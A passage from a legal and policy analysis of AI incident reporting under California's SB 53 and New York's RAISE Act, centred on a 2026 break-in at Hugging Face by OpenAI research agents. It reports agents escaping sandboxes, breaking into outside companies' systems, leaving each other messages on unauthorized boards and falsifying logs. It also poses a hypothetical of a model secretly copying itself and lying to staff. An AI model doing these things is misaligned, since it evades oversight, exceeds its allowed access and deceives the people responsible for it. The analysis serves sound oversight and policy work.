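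Asked about SB 53, OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers several factors, including whether humans could contain the model. He did not claim that the company was exempt, but said he could not classify the incident until the investigation was over. He spoke 20 days after OpenAI had announced that it was responsible for the break-in. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, so the deadline would already have passed if the break-in had been reportable.

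Snow told the committees that his office had met with frontier developers after the incidents to brief them on their reporting obligations and planned further meetings. It was also writing procedures for responding to reports of extreme AI incidents. He said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That principle is sensible, because the state would learn nothing about the dangers of frontier models from, for example, a theft of OpenAI's payroll records. But it does not explain why the break-in should fall outside the law, since Snow himself had stressed how unusual it was. Even OpenAI wanted the law to go further. In August it asked California to require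 monitoring for serious incidents during a model's development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### Other incidents in 2026

The break-in prompted Anthropic to search the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 logs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The outside firm running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access. The real organizations had names very similar to those of the invented targets in the tests. Guru said that no customer data was affected and that Anthropic had notified the organizations.

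None of this appears to be reportable. Nobody was hurt, and Guru's account contains no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic. Claude used a connection that someone had left open. At least one of the models was not a frontier model, so its conduct falls outside the reporting duty. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with less powerful models. Guru suggested that lawmakers might reconsider the computing threshold, since models below it can also do dangerous things.

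Other known incidents in 2026 raise similar issues:

- In April, an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, escaped from an isolated system. According to KQED, it sent a message to the researcher who had set the challenge and then went further, reaching the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so the evaluation exception would probably cover at least that part, even if the model had used deception.
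- In May, autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied the incident to OpenAI, which had not disclosed it. Damage to a website does not make an incident reportable unless it reaches the catastrophic threshold.
- On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI paused the model. An escape without an injury is not reportable as a loss of control.
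- Meta's systems also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

There are probably many more such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens across all the major AI companies. Some would be too minor to interest a state agency. Still, a few dozen reports a year would not overwhelm an office, so fear of too many reports is a weak reason to exclude intrusions into other companies' systems.

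### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the break-in

State Senator Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in if Newsom had signed it, because it could apply in several ways.

SB 1047 had a broader definition of a safety incident. The legal blog Inside Global Tech summarizes it as covering incidents that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm in one of four ways. Two of them fit the break-in well: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior not requested by a user", and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The other two concern model weights and unauthorized use. New York's 2025 bill had a very similar list.

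The bill also set a lower threshold for harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, gives it as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from related incidents. SB 53 requires twice as much damage, all from a single incident. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an early version of SB 1047, the critical harms included $500 million in damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it. Breaking into a company's servers is that kind of conduct, but the damage at Hugging Face was nowhere near $500 million.

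Wiener's claim therefore depends on whether the break-in demonstrably increased the risk of such harm. OpenAI could have objected, much as under SB 53, that an intrusion that did little damage is weak evidence of a risk of disaster. But the objection would have been weaker under SB 1047, because the whole event would have counted as evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody would have needed to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. The summary of the definition also mentions no exception for evaluations.

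SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's research model may well have cost that much, but outsiders cannot check. If it did, Wiener is probably right that the break-in would have been a safety incident under the bill.

It is much less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack. Calvin argued that by now California could have been setting up the bill's mandatory audits and requiring more precautions against loss of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Neither claim shows that an auditor would have noticed the flaws that let the agents out.

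The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recognized in its analysis that SB 53 was "much narrower than its predecessor". Asked about the veto, Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, only the legislature can update its definitions.

### What the state learned without a mandatory report

California learned a good deal about these incidents anyway, mostly at the same time as everyone else:

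| Date in 2026 | Source | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents had carried out the attack during an internal test |
| Early August | OpenAI, at Black Hat | Agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July |
| 10 August | OpenAI and Anthropic, at the Assembly hearing | The companies' accounts of the break-in and of Anthropic's three cases |
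| 26 August | METR | The number of agents involved, their reasoning and the falsified logs |
| Months after the event | Reuters | OpenAI's link to the hijacking of a German website in May |

Some information may also have reached officials privately. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Snow said Cal OES was working with the companies. Neither gave details. Mission Local reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation.

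Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. She was likely right about the Hugging Face attack. A mandatory report could have been a few sentences long, and OpenAI would have had 15 days to file it, so it might not have sent the report before its public announcement.

The public first learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim, which detected the intrusion, stopped it and published its disclosure before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. When no victim comes forward, the state depends on the AI developer to disclose the incident voluntarily. OpenAI's link to the German website became public through a news report, and OpenAI described the message boards its agents had used since May only after the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report incidents like these could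 have alerted Cal OES before July.

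## When a report is due and what it must say

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. The law firm Davis Polk calls this one of the most notable ways New York's RAISE Act departs from California's SB 53. But the two periods begin with different events, and a dispute over when a period began can move a deadline by more than the 12-day difference between them.

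### The event that starts each period

In California, a frontier developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The law does not define "discovering", and Cal OES's reporting page does not explain it.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours from either of two events:

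- "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred"
- learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred

A company can choose when to make a determination, but reasonable belief depends on what the company knows. If its evidence would convince a reasonable person that an incident has occurred, the 72 hours begin even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion, so putting off a determination does not extend the deadline.

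California's "discovering" probably requires more certainty than reasonable belief, because a company that only suspects an incident has not discovered one. But it probably doesn't require a committee to have classified the incident, since people normally discover something when they learn that it exists.

The RAISE Act does not specify whether the deadline runs from the day a company determines that an incident occurred or the day it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did, if those days differ. A company could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later date, but this argument seems weak. A company can hardly make a determination without such facts, so the determination will almost always come second. If the deadline ran from the determination, nobody could tell whether a company had missed it until the company either made a determination or clearly wasn't going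 to. The legislature's findings, in the New York State Senate's text of the March 2026 amendment, also favor the earlier date. They describe timely reports as essential for promptly informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

The drafting history gives the company a little support. In an earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate's website, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or learned facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Lawmakers later changed "learned of the incident" to require that the developer determine one had occurred, perhaps to give companies time to decide. But they kept the wording about reasonable belief, which limits the effect of the change.

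How much this matters depends on the kind of incident. If an uncontrolled model injures someone, the company may learn the facts and recognize the incident on the same day. If a model behaves deceptively, the company may know what it did weeks before deciding whether the behavior demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's representative told the California Assembly in August 2026 that he could not classify the Hugging Face break-in until the investigation was over. If New York's law had applied, and the 72 hours started only when a company determined that an incident had occurred, they would not yet have begun. Because the law also covers reasonable belief, officials could have asked whether OpenAI already knew enough to hold that belief.

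If a company discovers a theft of model weights in January and learns in September that the thieves used the model to hurt someone, the reporting periods in both states begin in September, because the theft alone was not reportable.

Neither law sets a deadline for investigating a suspicious event, so a company can take a long time to learn the facts. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a description of how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promised there to review every alert within a week would have to do so, but it does not have to promise any particular speed.

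### A worked timeline

Suppose on Monday, 4 January 2027, an engineer at a frontier developer notices that a very large file has moved between two of the company's servers. On 6 January her team finds that a model doing routine maintenance copied itself to the second server and told staff it had only moved some backups. Assume these facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. On 11 January the company's safety committee formally determines that one has.

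| Period begins with | Date | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief | 6 January | 9 January | 21 January |
| Formal determination | 11 January | 14 January | 26 January |

The anomaly on 4 January probably starts neither period, because an unexplained file transfer can be innocent.

The New York deadline is more likely to be 9 January than 14 January. In California, it is safer to assume 21 January, since the team knew by 6 January what the model had done. But the company has a better argument for the later date in California, 26 January, than in New York, because SB 53 does not mention reasonable belief.

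The company could also dispute the 6 January date. Its lawyers might say that the facts known that day showed deception but not an increased risk of catastrophe, and that the committee needed five more days to assess the risk. A proposed federal cybersecurity rule raises a similar problem. It would require companies to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, according to Akin Gump's *New CISA Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Requirements Proposed for Critical Infrastructure Companies*. CISA admitted that this timing is subjective and offered guidance, rather than an exact definition, on when to expect a reasonable belief. DIGIT could offer similar guidance for AI incidents, ideally with examples of deception.

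The starting event can matter more than the number of days. If the committee doesn't make its determination until 25 January, New York's deadline is 28 January, counting from the determination, while California's is still 21 January, counting from 6 January. New York's 72 hours would end after California's 15 days whenever more than 12 days passed between the reasonable belief and the determination.

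A company that both laws cover will probably write one report in time for the earlier deadline. Davis Polk advises companies to check their incident procedures against the RAISE Act because it requires faster reporting. Both states require the same contents, so the company in the example could file with DIGIT on 9 January and send Cal OES a copy the same day. It could also wait until 21 January to file with Cal OES.

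### The 24-hour duty in emergencies

Both laws add a shorter deadline for emergencies, in nearly identical words. A developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The appropriate authority depends on the nature of the incident and may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

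Neither law requires the company to make this disclosure to the office that receives AI incident reports, though some summaries describe it as a shorter deadline for the same report. The National Law Review writes that the time for notifying Cal OES "shrinks to 24 hours", and Davis Polk describes New York's duty in a similar way. If a model had tampered with a hospital's equipment, the appropriate authority might be the local police or a health agency. Cal OES could sometimes be suitable because it coordinates disaster response, but an office in New York's financial regulator seems very unlikely to be the best agency to call in an emergency.

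A developer that makes an emergency disclosure must still file the ordinary report. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* advises reporting to the DFS office within 72 hours even after alerting the police. The laws could be read otherwise, because both make the ordinary duty "subject to" the emergency one. But a company can easily do both, and if the emergency disclosure were enough, the AI offices might never hear about the most dangerous incidents.

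Suppose that on the morning of 8 January the team in the example finds that the copied model has gained access to the controls of a chemical plant. The company must alert an appropriate authority by the next morning. It must still report to DIGIT and Cal OES. Filling in the two states' online forms might not satisfy the emergency duty, since neither office can necessarily send anyone to the plant.

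The emergency duty applies only to critical safety incidents, which leaves a significant gap. Except in cases of deception, an incident qualifies only if somebody has already been harmed, so the imminent risk will usually be that more people get hurt. The laws do not specify what an emergency disclosure must contain, and a phone call might be enough.

### The four required items

An ordinary report must contain four things in both states:

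1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The earlier version of New York's bill did not include the question about internal use. Adding it was sensible, because officials know least about models that companies have not released. But neither law defines "internal use". A company's own engineers using a model to write code would clearly count, and a safety test before release probably would too. It is less clear whether an incident during training would count.

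The laws require a report to give "the date" of the incident but do not specify which date to use when an incident lasts several days, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

The company in the worked example could file this report:

> On 4 January 2027, one of our frontier models used deceptive techniques to subvert our monitoring. This qualifies as a critical safety incident because the deception happened outside any test meant to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. During routine maintenance, the model copied itself to another company server without permission and gave our staff a false account of what it had done. The incident involved internal use of the model.

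A strict official might object that the second sentence mostly restates the legal definition, but the third supplies facts to support it. The report would probably satisfy both laws. It would also leave the official with a lot of questions:

| Missing information | What the official cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Cause | Whether the model had some reason to copy itself, such as a message that engineers would soon replace it |
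| Detection | Whether the company's monitoring caught the copying or an engineer happened to notice it |
| Model | Which model was involved, and whether the public can use it |
| Safeguards | What should have stopped the model, and whether someone had switched it off |
| Earlier signs | Whether this model or an older one had done something similar before |
| Repair | Whether the company has deleted the copy, and whether the model still has access to the servers |

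Arnold and Llerena list similar questions about the Hugging Face break-in. Some would help outsiders judge how worrying the behavior was. For example, an escape from a badly built sandbox is less impressive than one from a good sandbox, and misbehavior under strong pressure from the task may be weak evidence of how a model acts in ordinary use. Others concern the company, including how long it took to detect the breach and how quickly it told the people affected. Arnold and Llerena also ask when OpenAI planned to restart its tests, and with what precautions.

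The answers affect what an official should do. If the model copied itself because of an unusual instruction in one experiment, the official may need to do nothing. If it did so without any prompting and the company sells the same model to hospitals, the official would want to know immediately, but the specimen report could describe either case.

A report due quickly can still be detailed. According to Day Pitney's *New 72-Hour Cyber Incident Notice Requirement for Critical Infrastructure Entities*, the federal law behind CISA's proposed rule requires companies to describe in detail a cyber incident and its effects on operations. They must also describe the security measures they had in place, the vulnerabilities the attacker exploited and the techniques it used. These requirements cover much of what the AI reports leave out, and the deadline is the same 72 hours. However, cybersecurity teams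 have long experience describing break-ins, and the cause of a model's behavior may be harder to find than a flaw in a program.

### Amended reports and later questions

A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" in either state, but it does not have to. Suppose the company in the example finds on 20 January that the same model had copied itself twice in December. It need not add this to its report on the January incident, although each earlier episode would need its own report if it also qualified as a critical safety incident. Nor does the company have to amend the report if it later discovers that it had misunderstood the cause.

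Officials in both states can call the company with questions, but the reporting provisions do not require it to answer. In New York, DIGIT may consider requiring more information under its general power to make rules, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) mentions "post-critical safety incident information". A rule could, for example, require every developer that reports an incident to explain its cause and the repairs within a month. SB 53's reporting provisions give Cal OES no similar power, because the regulations they authorize concern only which federal reporting standards a company may follow instead.

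### Speed and accuracy

The main argument for a fast report is that the danger may not be over. A copied model may still be running, or other companies may be using a model with the same flaw. New York's deadline gives officials a chance to learn of such problems while they can still act. DFS gives banks and insurers the same period to report cyber incidents.

Early accounts are often wrong. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. A month later, METR reported that most of the agents had instead been trying to learn about the scoring program. A report filed within 72 hours could easily have contained the same mistake, and officials might have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

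Meeting a short deadline also takes time from people who may be needed to stop the incident. The HIPAA Journal, which covers health privacy rules, describes a concern that the federal cyber rules could push healthcare organizations to put reporting ahead of patient safety. Two associations of healthcare technology executives, CHIME and AEHIS, asked CISA to require follow-up reports only when substantial new information had emerged, and to space them at least 72 hours or five days apart.

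These objections carry less weight against the four-item report. An engineer could write the specimen in 10 minutes, and it contains no theory about the cause that could prove wrong. Deciding whether the incident qualifies is harder, but New York's law offers some protection to a company that decides quickly, because its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that reports an incident on 9 January and finds an innocent explanation on 15 January should therefore have little to fear from the report.

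California gives a company up to 15 days to report, five times as long as New York, though both states require the same few sentences. The longer period gives the company time to rule out false alarms, and the 24-hour duty covers some urgent cases. But 15 days is a long time to wait for a warning, and the company does not have to use that time to find out what went wrong.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that when fast reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, the company should first send a simple notice, then a thorough report once it has resolved the incident or officials ask for one. They think that only a small number of the most severe incidents need a rapid response, and that many others, including the Hugging Face break-in, could have longer deadlines.

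Splitting the report seems better than either state's present rule, because officials need to know quickly that something has happened but can usually wait to learn why. The notice could be as short as the specimen, with one more sentence on whether the danger is continuing. The fuller report would answer the questions in the table above. It should have a fixed deadline, perhaps 30 or 60 days after the notice, since a company could otherwise delay it by treating the incident as unresolved. If the investigation was unfinished by then, the company could report its findings so far and list what it did not yet know.

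## Internal-use summaries, reports from the public and reports from employees

A developer that decides an event is not a critical safety incident does not have to send even a short report. The state could still learn about the event from the developer's internal-use summary, a member of the public or an employee.

### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers must send each agency a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained this requirement on the grounds that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and that companies' published transparency reports cover only released models. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies disclose these assessments publicly. Lawmakers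 replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries in the last weeks before the vote.

Few companies may have had to send internal-use summaries at first. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. The number has probably grown since then, and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53.

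By default, companies must send summaries every three months. In California, a company can switch to "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the company must request a different schedule and DIGIT must agree to it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats the two requirements as matching, but DIGIT could refuse a company's request to send only one summary a year. SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to refuse, so someone would have to persuade a court that a yearly schedule was unreasonable.

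The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called even the three-month schedule unnecessary. They also warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would try to get hold of the summaries. The warning is reasonable, and both laws require the agencies to restrict access. The complaint about frequency is weaker, since a company only has to summarize work it has already done.

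Neither law sets any minimum content. The public report that accompanies a new model must cover the results of the risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the confidential summary has no such list. Cal OES quotes the legal requirement on its reporting page and adds nothing to it. A company might therefore send only this:

> Between January and March, we assessed whether our models could evade our monitoring during internal use. We concluded that the catastrophic risk was low.

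An official could not tell from this which models the company had assessed, what the tests had found or whether any staff disagreed. Both laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not call the risk low if it had assessed it as high, but it could leave out almost everything else. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require more detail.

### Whether the duty discourages assessments

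A company that makes no assessments has nothing to summarize, so the duty could reward companies for not looking into their own risks.

The laws reduce this incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under California's SB 53, the framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. A company that promises quarterly assessments and skips one has broken the law. New York copied these requirements.

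However, each company writes its own framework. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with a vague framework could make few assessments without violating it.

Sending a summary carries little risk for a company. The summary is confidential, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The duty will therefore probably not stop companies from making assessments, but it may affect what they call an assessment, since neither law defines the word. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to record a worrying test result in a technical memo and leave out the term "catastrophic risk".

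The states could remove most of the advantage of not making an assessment by requiring companies to file a summary every quarter, even if they have nothing to summarize. A company that had made no assessment would have to say so, and an official could ask why.

### Reports from the public

Both agencies must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. California's portal accepts confidential reports from anyone. Each agency must review the reports that developers submit, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

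This discretion is understandable, because anyone who has had a disturbing conversation with a chatbot can file a report, and a small office could spend all its time on such complaints. But it also allows officials to leave a serious report unread.

The public form asks for the same four items as the developer's report, and an outsider will often be unable to supply them all. Hugging Face was unusually well informed for a victim, since it had worked out that the intruder was an AI system. If it had reported to Cal OES on 16 July 2026, when it made the break-in public, it could have supplied the following:

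| Item | What Hugging Face could have reported |
|---|---|
| Date | When it detected the intrusion and when it locked the agents out |
| Why the incident qualifies | Very little, because nobody was hurt and it could not know whether the agents had deceived their developer |
| Description | Which datasets and credentials the intruder had reached, and the signs that it was an AI system |
| Whether it involved internal use | Nothing, because OpenAI had not yet said that the agents were its own |

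Such a report would not, strictly speaking, have described a critical safety incident, but it could still have been useful, since neither law penalizes members of the public for reporting an event that turns out not to qualify.

In this case, Cal OES would have learned little that Hugging Face did not publish the same day. A confidential report would matter more if the victim wanted to avoid publicity. For example, a small software company might be willing to tell the state about a break-in but not its customers. If three such companies reported similar intrusions in the same week, an official could suspect a common source that no single company could see. The official would then have to ask the AI developers whether their agents were responsible, and the developers could decline to answer.

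A hospital would know that a patient had died during a cyberattack, and an independent researcher might find that a released model gives expert-level help with a weapon. But outsiders cannot see what happens inside a developer's systems. If a model deceives its developer and never touches anyone else's computers, the public is unlikely to find out.

### Which employees California protects

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition clearly includes someone who tests models for deception and excludes someone who sells subscriptions.

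Between those extremes, it is unclear whom the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, because the chapter counts a theft of model weights that causes property damage as a critical safety incident. A narrower reading would include only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

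A covered employee may report either of two things, given reasonable cause to believe it:

- A catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety.
- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency and reporting rules.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include Cal OES or the press. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority.

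Employees outside this group have some protection too. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, including Cal OES. An accountant who learned that the company had hidden a critical safety incident would be protected for reporting it. But if the incident was not reportable and the company broke no other law, the accountant would not have this protection, because only covered employees are protected for reporting a danger that involves no suspected violation.

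A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages for any harm suffered as a remedy, but Luskin objects that the law does not specify back pay or compensatory damages and expects litigation over them. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

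### The anonymous internal channel and the Attorney General's summary

Large frontier developers in California must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the concerns every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

This channel does not send information directly to the state. Directors cannot easily claim ignorance later, though, and an employee who gets an empty update each month has a stronger reason to go to the Attorney General. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably identify who made an anonymous report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but needs reasonable cause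 to be protected from retaliation under the new chapter, so someone sincere with weak evidence could use the channel properly and still lack that protection.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual anonymized and aggregated summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. This is separate from Cal OES's summary of incidents. New York's RAISE Act has no similar requirement.

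### The criticism of the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Lawmakers narrowed who was covered between 2 and 5 September 2025. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft and called the change concerning. A committee analysis acknowledged that outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) had lost protection. Some contractors may still qualify, because California defines "employee" broadly.

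Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This argument is less convincing here than it would be against protecting leaks to newspapers, because the law protects only disclosures to the authorities or within the company, and covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests.

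The categories of critical safety incident help determine who is covered, but a covered employee may report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. State Senator Scott Wiener was therefore right to tell Winshell that the protection applies before or after harm. Winshell also reports that employees generally have protection only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to be a misreading.

A better objection is that the threshold for danger is too high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but if an employee expects a model to kill 20 people, that harm is still below the threshold.

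### What New York law offers

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had its own protections for employees, contractors and corporate officers. Cooley notes that the March 2026 amendment removed them. Employees must now rely on Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry and is in several ways more generous than California's new chapter. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2022) sets out its terms:

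| | California: covered employees | California: all employees | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for risks of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of the law | A violation of the law, or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" |
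| Where they may report outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government agency | Any public body, which includes DIGIT and state legislators |
| Must they tell the employer first? | No | No | Usually |

New York has no 50-casualty threshold, so the employee who expects 20 deaths could report the danger there. If the company retaliates, a court can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay, and can add punitive damages if the retaliation was willful.

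The main drawback is that an employee must normally tell a supervisor about the problem and give the company a reasonable chance to correct it before going to a public body. There are exceptions for imminent and serious danger, and for employees who reasonably believe that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. An employee who wrongly assumes an exception applies could lose protection by reporting too early.

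Also, few people may be able to use the New York law. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and an engineer who works there would probably have to rely on California's protections, even when reporting to DIGIT.

### Which route is likeliest to reveal an unreported event

If a company wants to conceal an event, a report of it is most likely to come from an employee. The company writes the internal-use summary and can leave the event out, and outsiders notice only what is visible outside the company. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

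OpenAI's agents began using message boards without permission in May 2026. No outsider could have seen the boards before the agents attacked another company, but an employee who found them could have alerted the Attorney General two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. To do so, however, a member of the safety team would have needed reasonable cause to believe that agents leaving each other messages posed a catastrophic risk, and an engineer outside that team would have needed to suspect a violation of the law.

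Reporting can also put an employee's equity and career at risk. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that OpenAI staff could lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. SB 53 would probably bar a company from using such an agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but it does not help someone who fears never being hired in the industry again.

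Many events go unreported because the law does not require a report, and the company may have no strong wish to hide them. For these events, the internal-use summary could be a better source than reports from employees, because the company sends it regularly and no employee has to risk their career. The summary would need to include much more than the law now requires.

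## The receiving offices: staff, money and powers

Even a detailed report is useful only if state officials can understand it and act on it. California gave this job to Cal OES, a large emergency agency with many other duties. New York created an office for it, DIGIT, inside the department that regulates its banks and insurers. DIGIT has wider powers than Cal OES, but neither law lets the receiving office inspect a company or order it to stop using a model.

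### Cal OES and its cybersecurity center

Governor Newsom's proposed 2026–27 budget would give Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposal includes two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53. For comparison, the agenda lists three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing household pets in evacuations. In March the committee's staff recommended postponing a decision on the SB 53 request.

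Lawmakers had reason to expect a larger team. When they voted on SB 53, a floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed an estimate that Cal OES's costs might be "in the low millions of dollars annually", depending on how many staff it needed. The portal could also require a significant one-time sum. Newsom's administration later said that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the earlier fiscal estimates, but the floor analysis covered the amended bill.

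Two people can probably handle the filings they receive under the present law. Six companies each filing a summary every quarter would produce 24 a year, and some may be only a few sentences long. The narrow definition of a critical safety incident should also keep incident reports rare. Investigating a serious incident would be much harder. METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in took three people six days at OpenAI.

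The same budget proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53 and receives reports from employees. California therefore planned to assign four times as many people to enforcement and whistleblower reports as to the companies' own reports.

Within Cal OES, the portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. By statute, the center's main mission is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, infrastructure or computer networks (FindLaw, 2026). The Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol take part in it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*. *California AB 979*, an entry in ETO's database of AI laws, describes the center's Cyber Incident Response Team as the state's primary unit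 for detecting and responding to cyber threats. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) listed an expanded role for the center among the state's recent steps on AI and cybersecurity.

Such a center would be used to handling attacks like the one on Hugging Face. If AI agents broke into a California hospital, the center's staff could help the hospital and warn others. They would be less prepared for a report that a model had deceived its developer during routine maintenance, because there would be no network to defend and the hard part would be working out why the model did it.

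### Cal OES's technical staff

California has paid for AI expertise at the center, but mainly to write a playbook for sharing information about AI and cyber threats, which a 2025 law, AB 979, requires. Cal OES told lawmakers that this would take two limited-term employees with technical AI expertise, according to the California Legislature's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025). The budget agenda describes the SB 53 positions by mentioning only the two reporting channels, and does not specify what the people reading the reports should know.

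Cal OES has nonetheless recruited at least one specialist. Michael Chen, previously at the University of Oxford, helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53 published through the Carnegie Endowment. According to the guide's list of contributors, he now works at Cal OES, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's working group, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, has gone to OpenAI. The proposed SB 53 budget comes to about $309,000 per position, including any overheads, and the companies can pay far more.

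### DIGIT, registration and fees

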